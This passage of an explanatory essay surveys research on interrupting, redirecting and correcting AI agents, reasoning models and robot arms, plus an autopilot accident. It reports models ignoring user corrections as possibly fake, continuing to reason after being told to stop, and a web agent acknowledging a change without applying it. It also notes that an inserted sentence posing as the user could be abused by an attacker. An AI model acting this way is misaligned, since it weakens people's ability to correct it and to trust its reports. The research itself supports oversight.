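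Oren Perez, the law professor whose work Legal Theory Blog summarises, thinks the main gap is institutional. Of 39 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could start again. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where no usable stop existed, the missing element was legal or institutional in four cases out of five. The percentages are approximate because two language models classified the incidents, and deciding whether a missing stop is "institutional" takes considerable judgment. But the percentages fit his broader argument that a stop needs someone with the authority to order it and agreed evidence for doing so. With agents, several organisations may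 each control part of the work, so a stop by one can leave the rest running.

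## Changing the goal while the system is working

A redirection asks more of a system than a stop does, because the work continues and some of what the system has already done may still be useful. Suppose the agent on the shared drive has freed 20 GB and is halfway through compressing the video archive. The person then writes that 30 GB will do and that the archive is off limits. The agent now has to do four things:

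1. Take in the message while it can still make a difference.
2. Drop the assumptions that no longer hold. Its plan had a target of 50 GB and counted on space from the archive.
3. Repair what it has built on those assumptions. Half the archive is in a compressed file and has to come out again.
4. Plan again from there. It needs another 10 GB and should not start from the beginning.

An agent can fail at any of the last three steps and still reply that it has understood. A person deleting files by hand goes through the same steps, usually without noticing the first two.

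### When switching pays

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, worked out when a system should abandon a long action such as compressing a folder. It can run each long action to its end before choosing again, or it can reconsider at every step. Let *Q(s, o)* be the total reward it can expect if it continues the long action *o* from its current state *s*. Let *V(s)* be the reward it can expect if it chooses again now, by its usual rule for picking long actions. The system switches whenever

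*Q(s, o) < V(s)*

The paper proves that a system which switches in this way never does worse, on average, than one that always finishes what it started, because each switch replaces a continuation with a more valuable one. If the system has any chance of meeting a situation where it would switch, it does strictly better. In the paper's example, a robot travelling between landmarks cuts the corner by turning towards the next landmark before it reaches the current one.

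Suppose the agent loses one point for every minute until it finishes. Compressing a folder will take another 20 minutes, but the agent has just found duplicate installers it could delete to free the same space. Undoing the half-finished compression would take 3 minutes, and deleting the installers would take 1. Continuing would lose 20 points and switching would lose 4, so the agent should switch. If the compression needed only 2 more minutes, the agent should finish it.

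The theorem assumes that the system knows these values correctly and that its picture of the current state includes everything that affects what happens next. An agent that forgot about the half-compressed folder would value switching at −1, and would switch even with 2 minutes left. The theorem also assumes that the rewards stay the same, but a redirection changes them. If the agent keeps using values it worked out for the old goal, reconsidering at every step won't help. The theorem is a good argument for building systems that can switch at any moment, but it doesn't show whether a system can get the new values right from one sentence.

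### Updates in the middle of reasoning

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, so a message can arrive while they are still working. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut off this reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of its usual length, inserted a message and let the model continue. In one test, the message corrected a detail of a maths or programming problem, for example that a jury's scores start at 1, not 0. The models could not reach the right answer without the correction.

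Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. When it came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the resulting errors involved what the researchers call self-doubt. In these cases, the model treated the correction as possibly fake and continued with the original problem, despite instructions to expect updates. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying that the update came from the user, solved the problem on two easier sets of maths questions but helped less with competition maths and programming. This fix is easy to apply, but it weakens a useful defence, because an attacker who can insert text could add the same sentence.

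When a model did incorporate an update, continuing usually took less reasoning than starting again. On programming problems, one model never used more than 110% of its original amount of reasoning, even when the update came late.

Wu and colleagues also changed the time available. When asked to hurry, some models stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on harder problems fell by up to 30%. When told to stop reasoning and answer immediately, they sometimes kept reasoning inside the answer, which could then be ten times as long as usual.

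These results come mainly from fairly small open-weight models, because outsiders could not insert text in the middle of the reasoning through the interfaces to commercial models. Size seemed to matter up to a point. A very small model handled updates badly, while two larger ones from the same family responded appropriately.

### The wrong starting point

An agent working on a website has more to repair, because its earlier clicks have changed what is on the page. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on five websites, which were a forum, a coding platform, a shop, the administration pages of a shop and a map. A language model rewrote each request so that the agent would need a later message to get it right, and the researchers checked the results. There were three kinds of message:

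- An addition supplies a detail that the first request left out.
- A revision corrects a detail that the first request got wrong.
- A retraction withdraws a condition that the user didn't need.

The researchers first let the agent carry out the faulty request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, sent the message and let the agent continue. The table shows how often each model met the final request. The rates in brackets are for agents that never received the message.

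| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

These percentages are calculated from Zou and colleagues' counts of outcomes. Their own summary puts Mistral slightly higher on additions, at about 23%.

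Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. When an agent succeeded on an addition both with and without the message, it generally took slightly fewer actions with it, which suggests that agents were building on their earlier work instead of starting again. But telling an agent about a change could also hurt its performance. Of the 21 tasks where Mistral met the final request without receiving the retraction, it failed 10 when it did receive it. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

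One map task shows how an agent can read a user's new message and still fail to act on it. The user asked for a comparison of walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. After the agent had opened the directions page, filled in a starting point and clicked "Go", the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum in the city. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. A user who saw only the acknowledgement would have had no reason to check. In the successful run, the agent edited the form and recalculated the route before answering.

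The bracketed figures are a poor measure of how much a late change hurts performance, because those agents never received the missing information. To measure the effect of the delay alone, the researchers would have had to compare each interrupted agent with one that had the full request from the start. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that many of Opus's failures were on tasks it would have failed anyway.

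Some indirect evidence suggests that repeated changes are harder. Opus succeeded on 42% of tasks when the researchers spread the missing information over three messages, compared with 52% to 55% when they gave it in one, although the final requests were the same. But the agents may also have had too few actions left after the third message. Opus did not do worse when a single message came later, succeeding on 47% of tasks when it arrived 20% of the way through and on 57% when it arrived 80% of the way through. Several rows of the published figures for other models are identical, so it is unclear whether late changes lower the success rates of weaker agents more. All six models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

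### Requirements that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) made the comparison that InterruptBench leaves out, but for conversations rather than agents on websites. It tested 15 models on 600 instructions, each given in three ways: in its original form, split into small pieces in one message, and split into the same pieces with one per message.

In one example, a boy wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered "three hours" and then has to replace that answer.

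The models kept 95.1% of their original performance when all the pieces came in one message, so the rewording did little damage. Performance fell by 39% on average when each piece came in a separate message. The models could still do the tasks, since their best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on those guesses. In a smaller test of two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

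Newer models still do worse when information is spread over several messages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison and scored performance from 0 to 1. Spreading the information out lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 0.137, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. They then replaced each of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and asked for the final answer again. On tasks with a clear right answer, this corrected 51% of the wrong answers but made 15% of the right ones wrong. Results improved considerably on tasks that involved calling software functions and got worse on coding tasks.

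This makes sense if an early draft of a program is often worth keeping, while an early guess at a function call mostly gets in the way. An agent whose goal changes partway through must also judge which of its unfinished work to keep, since keeping or deleting everything would be crude.

Users can reduce the problem by repeating themselves. On four of the tasks in Laban and Hayashi's study, GPT-4o scored 59 out of 100 when the pieces of a request arrived one by one, 77 when a last message repeated them all, and 91 when the first message contained them all. If a chat has gone wrong, the user may do best to start a new one with the whole request, though this throws away any useful work. Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes models that learned from their own answers and recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on a set of maths problems.

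### Vague requests to coding agents

Coding agents must reconcile each new requirement with both the earlier conversation and earlier files. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 75 programming tasks in two ways. In one, the agent received every requirement at the start. In the other, a language model played a terse senior developer who began with a vague request, inspected the agent's files and revealed the requirements gradually.

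| Model | All requirements at the start | Requirements revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks when they received the requirements gradually. They also took more than three times as many steps, and the average cost of a task with Opus rose from $5.09 to $11.80. Forgotten requirements and ordinary programming mistakes each caused about a third of the failures. Another 12% occurred because the simulated developer never mentioned the requirement. That is a fault in the test, so the true loss is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows.

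The developer's manner doesn't explain most of the drop, because Opus still solved only 29% of the tasks with a plainer simulated user who gave the requirements when asked. However, simulated users may behave differently from real ones. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tried a similar simulated developer on recorded coding sessions, and in 70% of replays it asked for work that the real user had never requested. They also found that which model ranked best depended on how users steered the models.

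A complete list of requirements is also a better starting point than most people have. Many discover what they want only when they see a draft, but would discover it gradually if they wrote the code themselves. For them, the relevant comparison is between redirecting an agent and revising their own code, and Raghavendra and colleagues did not test that comparison.

### A new instruction for a moving arm

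Robots that follow everyday language often fail when the instruction changes during a movement. In *SwitchVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two standard vision-language-action models in a simulated tabletop scene. Both completed more than 90% of tasks when the instruction stayed the same. When it changed before the arm had touched anything, they succeeded about 41% of the time. Once the arm was in contact with an object, the success rate fell to between 8% and 11%.

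*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how developers train these models. Each demonstration normally has one instruction from beginning to end. Once the gripper is close to a bowl, the camera image is enough to predict the next movement, so the model can learn to ignore the instruction. *Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a new instruction changed the arm's movement in three models. The effect shrank to between a tenth and a hundredth of its starting size as the gripper approached an object.

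*DeRail* (2026) finds that the five models it covers generally fail more often when the instruction changes later. On one set of simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 90% of the time when the instruction changed after 10 time steps, but only 34% of the time when it changed after 25. The researchers discarded any movements the robot had already computed for the old instruction, so those can't explain the failures.

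They also trained a model on the instruction "remain still" and gave it that instruction in the middle of a task. If the gripper was already close to an object, the arm often kept moving towards it. A spoken stop that has to pass through such a model is therefore unreliable. This is a strong reason to have an emergency stop that bypasses the model.

Each of the four groups also proposes a different remedy. Li and colleagues trained their model on demonstrations played backwards, so that an arm holding the wrong object puts it back before starting the new task. The model succeeded in 51% of task changes made during contact. The scoring favoured it, though, because a change counted as a success only if the arm dealt with the old task in the way Li and colleagues had designed.

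In *ReSteer*, Chen and colleagues generated movements that lead from the middle of one task into another and added them to the training data. They then trained the model further on its own successful switches. In simulation, this raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues instead steer the arm back to a position where the new task normally begins. This raised success rates from 3–26% to 47–65% without retraining. So the models could already do the new task, but often not from where the old task had left the arm.

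The method in *DeRail* asks the model what it would do under both instructions and exaggerates the difference:

*corrected movement = new movement + weight × (new movement − old movement)*

Suppose the old instruction would move the gripper 10 mm to the left, and the new one would move it 6 mm to the left. The new instruction shifts the movement 4 mm to the right, but the gripper still heads for the old object. With a weight of 2, the correction adds twice that difference, 8 mm to the right, to the new movement, so the gripper moves 2 mm to the right. In trials on a real arm that had to switch between a red and a blue block, the correction raised successes from 22 to 52 out of 80.

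Someone steering an arm with a joystick can redirect it from any position by pushing the stick another way. None of these experiments included a joystick, but with success rates this low, spoken goals are probably worse than a joystick for redirecting an arm at present. Until the models improve, a person can stop the arm, return it to its starting position and give the new instruction. This takes longer, and the arm may first have to put down what it is holding.

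### When a swarm should be left alone

In the cases so far, redirecting a system earlier has usually been better, but it can be worse in a swarm, where many simple robots coordinate by reacting to their neighbours. A swarm sometimes does better if the operator waits before sending a new command, which researchers call neglect benevolence. Studies including *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014) show that sending a new goal as soon as possible doesn't always get the swarm there soonest.

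Suppose 30 robots are turning from north to east, and each steers towards the average direction of its neighbours within radio range. When half of them have turned, the operator orders the swarm west. The robots facing east have to make a half turn, while those facing north need only a quarter turn. The two groups may drift apart, and if they lose radio contact, the swarm splits. If the operator had waited a few seconds, all 30 would have been facing east and could have turned together.

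This is consistent with Sutton, Precup and Singh's theorem, because an operator who knew the correct values would account for the risk of a split, see that switching immediately was worth less than letting the turn finish, and wait. But while people can easily see where a swarm is heading, they may not be able to tell whether it has settled enough to take another command.

Whether an operator should intervene at all also depends on the environment. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) describes an experiment in which robot swarms searched for and collected items. The swarms did best with no operator influence in simple environments, but in complex ones they did best when the operator could select and direct some of the robots, presumably because the operator could recognise problems that the robots' simple rules did not cover.

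## Correcting one step without restating the goal

Sometimes the goal is right and only one detail is wrong. Suppose a robot arm packing a sponge into a bag has stopped two centimetres too far to the right. Someone steering it with a joystick would nudge it left, while someone who gave it a goal can say "a bit to the left", which helps only if the robot changes its movement in response. McCandlish's operators had no way to make such a correction while a routine ran. In tests, most robots that accept everyday language respond poorly to advice about how to move, even though people can say anything to them.

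### Telling a robot how to do its task

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instructions that specify what to do ("put the carrot on the plate") from instructions that specify how to do it ("grasp the carrot by its green end"). The researchers ran five vision-language-action (VLA) models on short simulated tasks and collected 684 failures. Another AI model watched a video of each failure and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 fitted what had gone wrong. The robot then retried each failed task from the beginning under three conditions.

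| What changed on the new attempt | Failures that became successes |
|---|---|
| Only the random numbers that vary the robot's movements | 21% |
| The instruction now included the correction | 10% |
| The instruction now included a reversed correction, such as "right" in place of "left" | 8% |

These percentages combine the published results for all five models. The first row has an advantage because the robots in the other two rows kept the random numbers that had already led to failure. The fairer comparison is between the second and third rows, where good advice did barely better than the opposite advice. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models.

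Advice during the task didn't help either. The robot's success rate fell by about one percentage point when a second model monitored it and gave advice only when it detected a failure, and by 13 to 17 points when the second model gave an instruction for every small step. Some of the advice was probably wrong, since it came from a fairly small model.

One reason may be that robots can often do well in tests without using the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never received instructions succeeded at 24 simulated kitchen tasks 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) finds that models given a new instruction in a familiar scene often do what they learned to do in that scene.

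*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that π0.5, a widely used robot model, still completed some task in 94% of runs when it received an empty instruction. It completed the intended task in only 9% of those runs, compared with 96% when it was told to do that task. So the instruction affected which task the robot performed, but the robot usually completed a task even without one.

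However, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that changing direction words strongly affected the internal processing of π0.5 and another recent model, GR00T N1.7, while rephrasing an instruction had little effect. This is encouraging for corrections such as "a bit to the left", but a large change inside the model doesn't guarantee that the arm ends up in the right place.

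*ReSteer* attributes failed redirections to training demonstrations that each have only one instruction, and Park and colleagues suspect the same cause. A model trained this way gets little practice connecting words with particular movements.

### Training robots to take small commands

Some developers have deliberately added a way to correct one step without restating the goal. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage model. The first stage turns the task and the camera image into a short phrase, such as "move arm forward". The second uses the phrase, the task and the image to compute the movement. A person who sees the arm going wrong can press a key and type "move arm left", and the second stage carries out that phrase instead. When the person leaves correction mode, the model goes back to choosing its own phrases for the same task.

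To train the second stage, the researchers used a program to label 100,000 demonstrations with more than 2,500 different phrases describing how the robot had moved. They tested the robot ten times on each of eight difficult tasks, such as opening a pistachio jar and pulling a napkin from a dispenser. RT-H succeeded 40% of the time on its own, compared with 25% for RT-2, an earlier model that didn't use the phrases. With a person correcting the phrases, RT-H succeeded almost every time, so it could evidently make the right movements but often chose the wrong ones.

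A phrase still gives less control than a joystick. After "move arm forward", RT-H might also tilt the gripper towards the napkin or turn it to avoid hitting a cereal dispenser. This usually helps, since the person doesn't have to specify every joint. But if the arm keeps overshooting a bowl when told to move left, correcting it in words can take longer than steering it by hand.

The phrases had another advantage when Belkhale and colleagues used people's corrections as training data. With 30 corrected attempts per task, RT-H's success rate rose from 40% to 63%. RT-2 received the same number of corrections from people who steered the arm with virtual-reality controls, and its success rate fell from 25% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the hand-steered movements differed too much from those in the model's earlier training data.

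Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, used spoken corrections with a two-armed robot on longer tasks. An upper model chooses instructions and a lower model carries them out. The user says "stop" and then something like "use the sponge to open the bag wider", which temporarily replaces the upper model's instruction. The people giving corrections had no background in robotics or computer science. The researchers ran 20 trials of each task with each method.

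| Task | One model, no corrections | Two models, no corrections | Gain from spoken corrections, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack three items into a small bag | 0% | 0% | 25–50 |
| Make trail mix with three ingredients | 5% | 20% | 30–45 |
| Clean 12 gummy bears off a plate | 55% | 60% | 15–25 |

The gains are measured against the two-model system and cover the intermediate stages of each task as well as the end. Even with someone correcting it, the robot packed all three items in at most half of the trials. Shi and colleagues attribute the failures to the lower model, which could not always do what people asked.

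The robot could follow some small adjustments, such as "a bit to the left", because it had been trained on demonstrations of them. When operators watching an early version wished they could tell the robot to move its gripper slightly, the team recorded a demonstration of that adjustment, labeled it with its name, and added it to the training data.

Users of both these systems mostly have to think in terms of movements. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) lets them say what is wrong instead. If the robot picks up a bowl while clearing a table and the user says "that's not trash", the upper model identifies what the gripper is holding and sends the lower model an instruction to put the bowl back. The upper model re-evaluates its instruction every second, and immediately when the user speaks.

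The researchers tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task and method. The person scoring the trials did not know which system was running. Hi Robot's instructions matched the user's wishes over 40% more often than those of GPT-4o in the same role. The lower model on its own did not react to comments during a task. For Hi Robot's training, an AI model invented comments that a user might plausibly have made at each point in the demonstrations. A version trained without these comments ignored remarks such as "this is not trash".

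Letting people correct one step without restating the goal makes correction easier, but it gives the system one more thing to misinterpret. "Leave it alone" could refer to a cup or to everything left on the table, and a robot that guesses wrong needs a second correction.

By 2026, robots accepted a wider range of small commands. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) expanded 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands. Some give a direction, others a point or path in the camera image. A person who could use every kind of command, but give only one every two seconds, completed nearly 100% of tasks. Each kind of command, used alone, also worked better than repeating the overall task.

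Chen and colleagues also describe an AI supervisor that lacked such commands and could name only subtasks. When it told the robot to grasp a screw, the robot picked up a corn cob. The supervisor told it to release the corn and grasp the screw, but the robot picked up the corn again and, on the next attempt, a mushroom. The supervisor recognised the mistake each time but had no command for "up and to the left". A person who can only restate the goal is in much the same position.

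*π0.7* (2026) describes a robot model that people can guide through an unfamiliar task step by step. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the model failed because its robot training data contained no examples. It could do the task when a person gave it a series of instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Success rates on new tasks were generally between 60% and 80%, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones. Its developers had trained it on detailed instructions for individual steps, much as the teams behind the other systems had.

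So people don't have to lose the ability to correct a step when they give goal-level commands. But in all of these robots, developers had to add fine control back and decide which details people could control.

### Details the training left out

Park and colleagues tested the effect of training labels more directly. They kept the robots' demonstrations the same, added a sentence describing each stage of the movement (about 273,000 in all), and retrained the models. When they gave these models pairs of opposite corrections, such as "left" and "right", the arm's path differed in the right direction in 84% of cases. Models with the same amount of extra training but the old labels did so in 53% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, which is good evidence that the labels made the difference.

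However, the retrained models did not consistently complete more tasks. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) found a much larger benefit in a different set of simulated kitchen tasks, where step-level instructions raised the success rate from about 17% to as much as 52%. The benefit probably depends on how often the original instruction leaves out something the robot needs.

The new skill also didn't extend far beyond directions. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, a transparent barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the robots were told which side was open. They completed the task only when they passed over the barrier. In another test, robots told to grasp the carrot by a particular end chose the correct end about as often as they would by chance, or less often. The added sentences had rarely mentioned such details. The barrier test is harsh because the barrier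 was invisible to the robot's camera, but a person with a joystick could have followed the same instruction.

People also phrase things differently from the training data, which *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) describes as much narrower and more repetitive than ordinary speech. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), the success rate of the small model SmolVLA fell from 71% to 12% when the instruction described an object in new words and mentioned its mass. The new words caused most of the drop. Another model, π0.5, was hardly affected, so this problem may be fading.

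One remedy is to translate requests into wording that suits the robot, even if it sounds strange to a person. *VLA Grounder* (2026) does this, for example changing "pick up the tape" to "pick up the black circle". In tests on a real arm, the gripper reached the right object 38 times out of 50 with the method, up from 26 without it, though the method made no difference for the tape.

Some corrections are hard to put into words, such as exactly how far to tilt a jug. *InteractVLA* (2026) compares two ways for an AI agent to guide a robot, one using only language and the other using target positions for the gripper. Using target positions instead of language raised the average score for pouring water from 38.5 to 79.2 over 30 trials, and cut the time needed to move a cube from 165 seconds to 68. The supervisor was an AI system, but a person would have the same difficulty describing an angle.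 *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) lets a person correct a robot that is heading for the wrong block without using language, by inserting a short movement into the robot's own plan.

### What a robot learns from a push

Someone standing beside a robot can also push its arm to where it should be. Robots designed to work near people usually give way to a push, then return to their planned path when the person lets go. If the whole path is wrong, the person has to keep pushing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot treat a push as evidence of what the person wants and change how it does the rest of the task accordingly.

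Their robot rates each possible path by a few features, such as its height above the table and its distance from a laptop. Each feature has a weight, and a path's score is

*score = (weight × height) + (weight × distance from the laptop)*

A positive weight means that the robot prefers more of the feature, and a negative weight means that it prefers less. A push bends the planned path into a corrected one. The robot then updates each weight in proportion to how much the feature has changed:

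*new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature on corrected path − feature on original path)*

Suppose the arm is carrying coffee across a desk. Its initial weights slightly favor low paths and are neutral about the laptop. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop and accidentally lifts it a little. With features scored from 0 to 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the weights change as follows.

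| Feature | Original path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Height above the table | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 |

The robot now plans a path that stays away from the laptop, and it would avoid a second laptop further along without another push. A person with a joystick would have to steer around both. But the robot has also learned to carry the coffee high, which reverses its earlier preference and isn't what the person wanted. If the arm had returned to its old path after the push, it would have avoided learning this false preference, but it would also have learned nothing about laptops.

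Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. It happens easily because people can't move an arm with many joints in exactly one direction. To prevent it, they update only the feature that the person most likely meant to change. In the example, that is the distance from the laptop, so the height weight stays at −0.05. But someone who wants to change both features has to push at least twice.

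In a user study with a seven-jointed arm, participants taught the robot to do its task correctly by pushing it, and they preferred it to one that did not learn. More careful pushing won't fix some errors, because the robot can explain a push only in terms of features its designers have listed. If the person was keeping the coffee away from a stack of letters, and the letters aren't a listed feature, the robot may conclude that they care about the laptop. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) adds that complicated tasks often need several corrections, and that a robot loses information if it interprets each one separately.

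### Pointing at part of an answer

Small corrections can also be hard to make with software. Someone who asks a chatbot to change one sentence of a letter first has to describe which sentence they mean. The chatbot may then write out the whole letter again and change other sentences too.

*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface on top of ChatGPT that keeps the text, code or drawing visible. Users can select one part and apply a request only to that part, or point at an object instead of describing it. They can also save a request as a toolbar button and undo changes. The program turns these actions into detailed prompts for the model. In a study, participants made edits 50% faster than with ordinary ChatGPT and used half as many prompts, which were 72% shorter.

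This combines the two sides of the 1997 debate. The user has visible objects and reversible steps, as Shneiderman wanted, while a model works out the details of each change. Newer models are probably better at finding the sentence a user describes, so pointing may have less of an advantage for text than it did. But clicking on one of forty identical circles in a drawing should still be quicker than describing it.

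DirectGPT's users were editing finished output, so they could take their time. An agent that is still working needs to show its next actions early enough for people to change them. On the shared drive, the agent could list the files it plans to delete with a tick box beside each one, so the person could keep one spreadsheet with a click. If the person typed "keep the budget" instead, the message might match three files, and the agent could pick the wrong one. The tick boxes are useful only if the agent shows the list before it starts deleting and rereads each file's box just before removing that file.

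## Taking over by hand

When neither a new goal nor a small correction works, a person can still do the job directly. This requires a working manual control, a system that yields to it, and a person who has the skill and knows the current state of the work. On the shared drive, the agent may keep deleting files from a folder after someone opens it to take over, and that person may not know which files are already gone.

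### An autopilot that pushed back

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, was flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), he accidentally triggered a lever that selects go-around mode, in which the aircraft adds thrust and abandons the landing. The aircraft rose above its approach path. The crew then switched on the autopilots without cancelling the mode and kept trying to land.

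On the captain's instructions, the first officer pushed the control wheel forward. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, to lower the nose. The autopilot's goal was still to climb, so it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface that carries the elevators, to raise the nose. While he kept pushing, the stabiliser moved to its limit. The crew got no warning that the two surfaces were working against each other.

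According to the University of Bielefeld's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*, about 40 seconds passed between the captain noticing the mode and the crew disconnecting the autopilot. Disconnecting it did not return the stabiliser to its earlier position. An automatic protection against stalling then added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took the controls and decided to climb away, but the aircraft rose steeply, stalled and crashed. Seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to the NTSB (1994).

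The crew's manual control moved the elevators as it should. But the autopilot countered the first officer's push as a disturbance, much as it would counter a gust of wind to hold its path in rough air. A system that checks its results against a goal is liable to resist a person's correction like this unless its designers give it a way to recognise one.

Airbus had already designed a remedy, which disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. It had only recommended the change, and China Airlines had not yet made it to this aircraft. After the crash, Taiwan's authorities told the airline to install it promptly. French regulators gave operators 24 months, and American regulators 60 days. The commission asked Airbus to review the design so that a firm push would let crews control the aircraft safely at any altitude, and recommended a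 warning for when the stabiliser nears its limit or keeps moving.

The commission also blamed the crew for poor coordination and for not understanding the override. But it doubted that training could fully prepare people for functions they rarely use, especially under stress, so it wanted a design that allowed for this. If an autopilot yields more easily, a pilot who leans on the wheel might disconnect it without noticing. A clear warning reduces that risk, which seems smaller than the risk of an autopilot working against the crew.

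### Skills that people no longer practise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining human part harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and deal with whatever it can't handle. The operators get little practice at the work, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal operation. Operators of a very reliable system may therefore need the most training, because they almost never get to practise by running it themselves.

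Bainbridge also distinguished skill from knowledge of the current situation. Operators in process plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't get that time, however skilled they are.

Evidence from airline pilots supports part of this argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015) reports that the pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of their position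 was "flat-out intellectual work", and that problems with this work worried the team more.

So pilots may keep their skill at handling the controls better than Bainbridge feared, while the thinking that guides it is more fragile. The study did not follow its pilots from before they began to rely on automation, so it can't show how much skill each had lost. It also included only sixteen pilots.

Programmers who give their work to AI may never learn to do it themselves. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior programmers, who had 35 minutes to build two features using a Python library they didn't know. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The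 debugging gap matters because people often take over from a coding agent to find out why its code fails.

The AI group's results varied with how people used the assistant. According to Anthropic, four participants who left all the coding to it finished fastest and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked it about that code scored 86%. Engineer's Codex fairly objects that a group of two is statistically meaningless, that the quiz left out code writing, and that absorbing a 35-minute tutorial is hardly skill formation. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who cared more about understanding may have asked more questions.

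Other experiments support the main result, though it doesn't hold for every use of AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code just after the session, compared with 48% of those who had used it. At a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, includes a 211-person study by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains went mostly to people who asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

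People who delegate a whole task therefore probably learn less about it and are less prepared to take it over. None of these experiments shows that experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

### The first seconds at the wheel

Drivers of partly automated cars usually know how to drive, but they may not be paying attention when they need to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from an alert or a critical event to the driver's first action, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

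| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Looking at another task, hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
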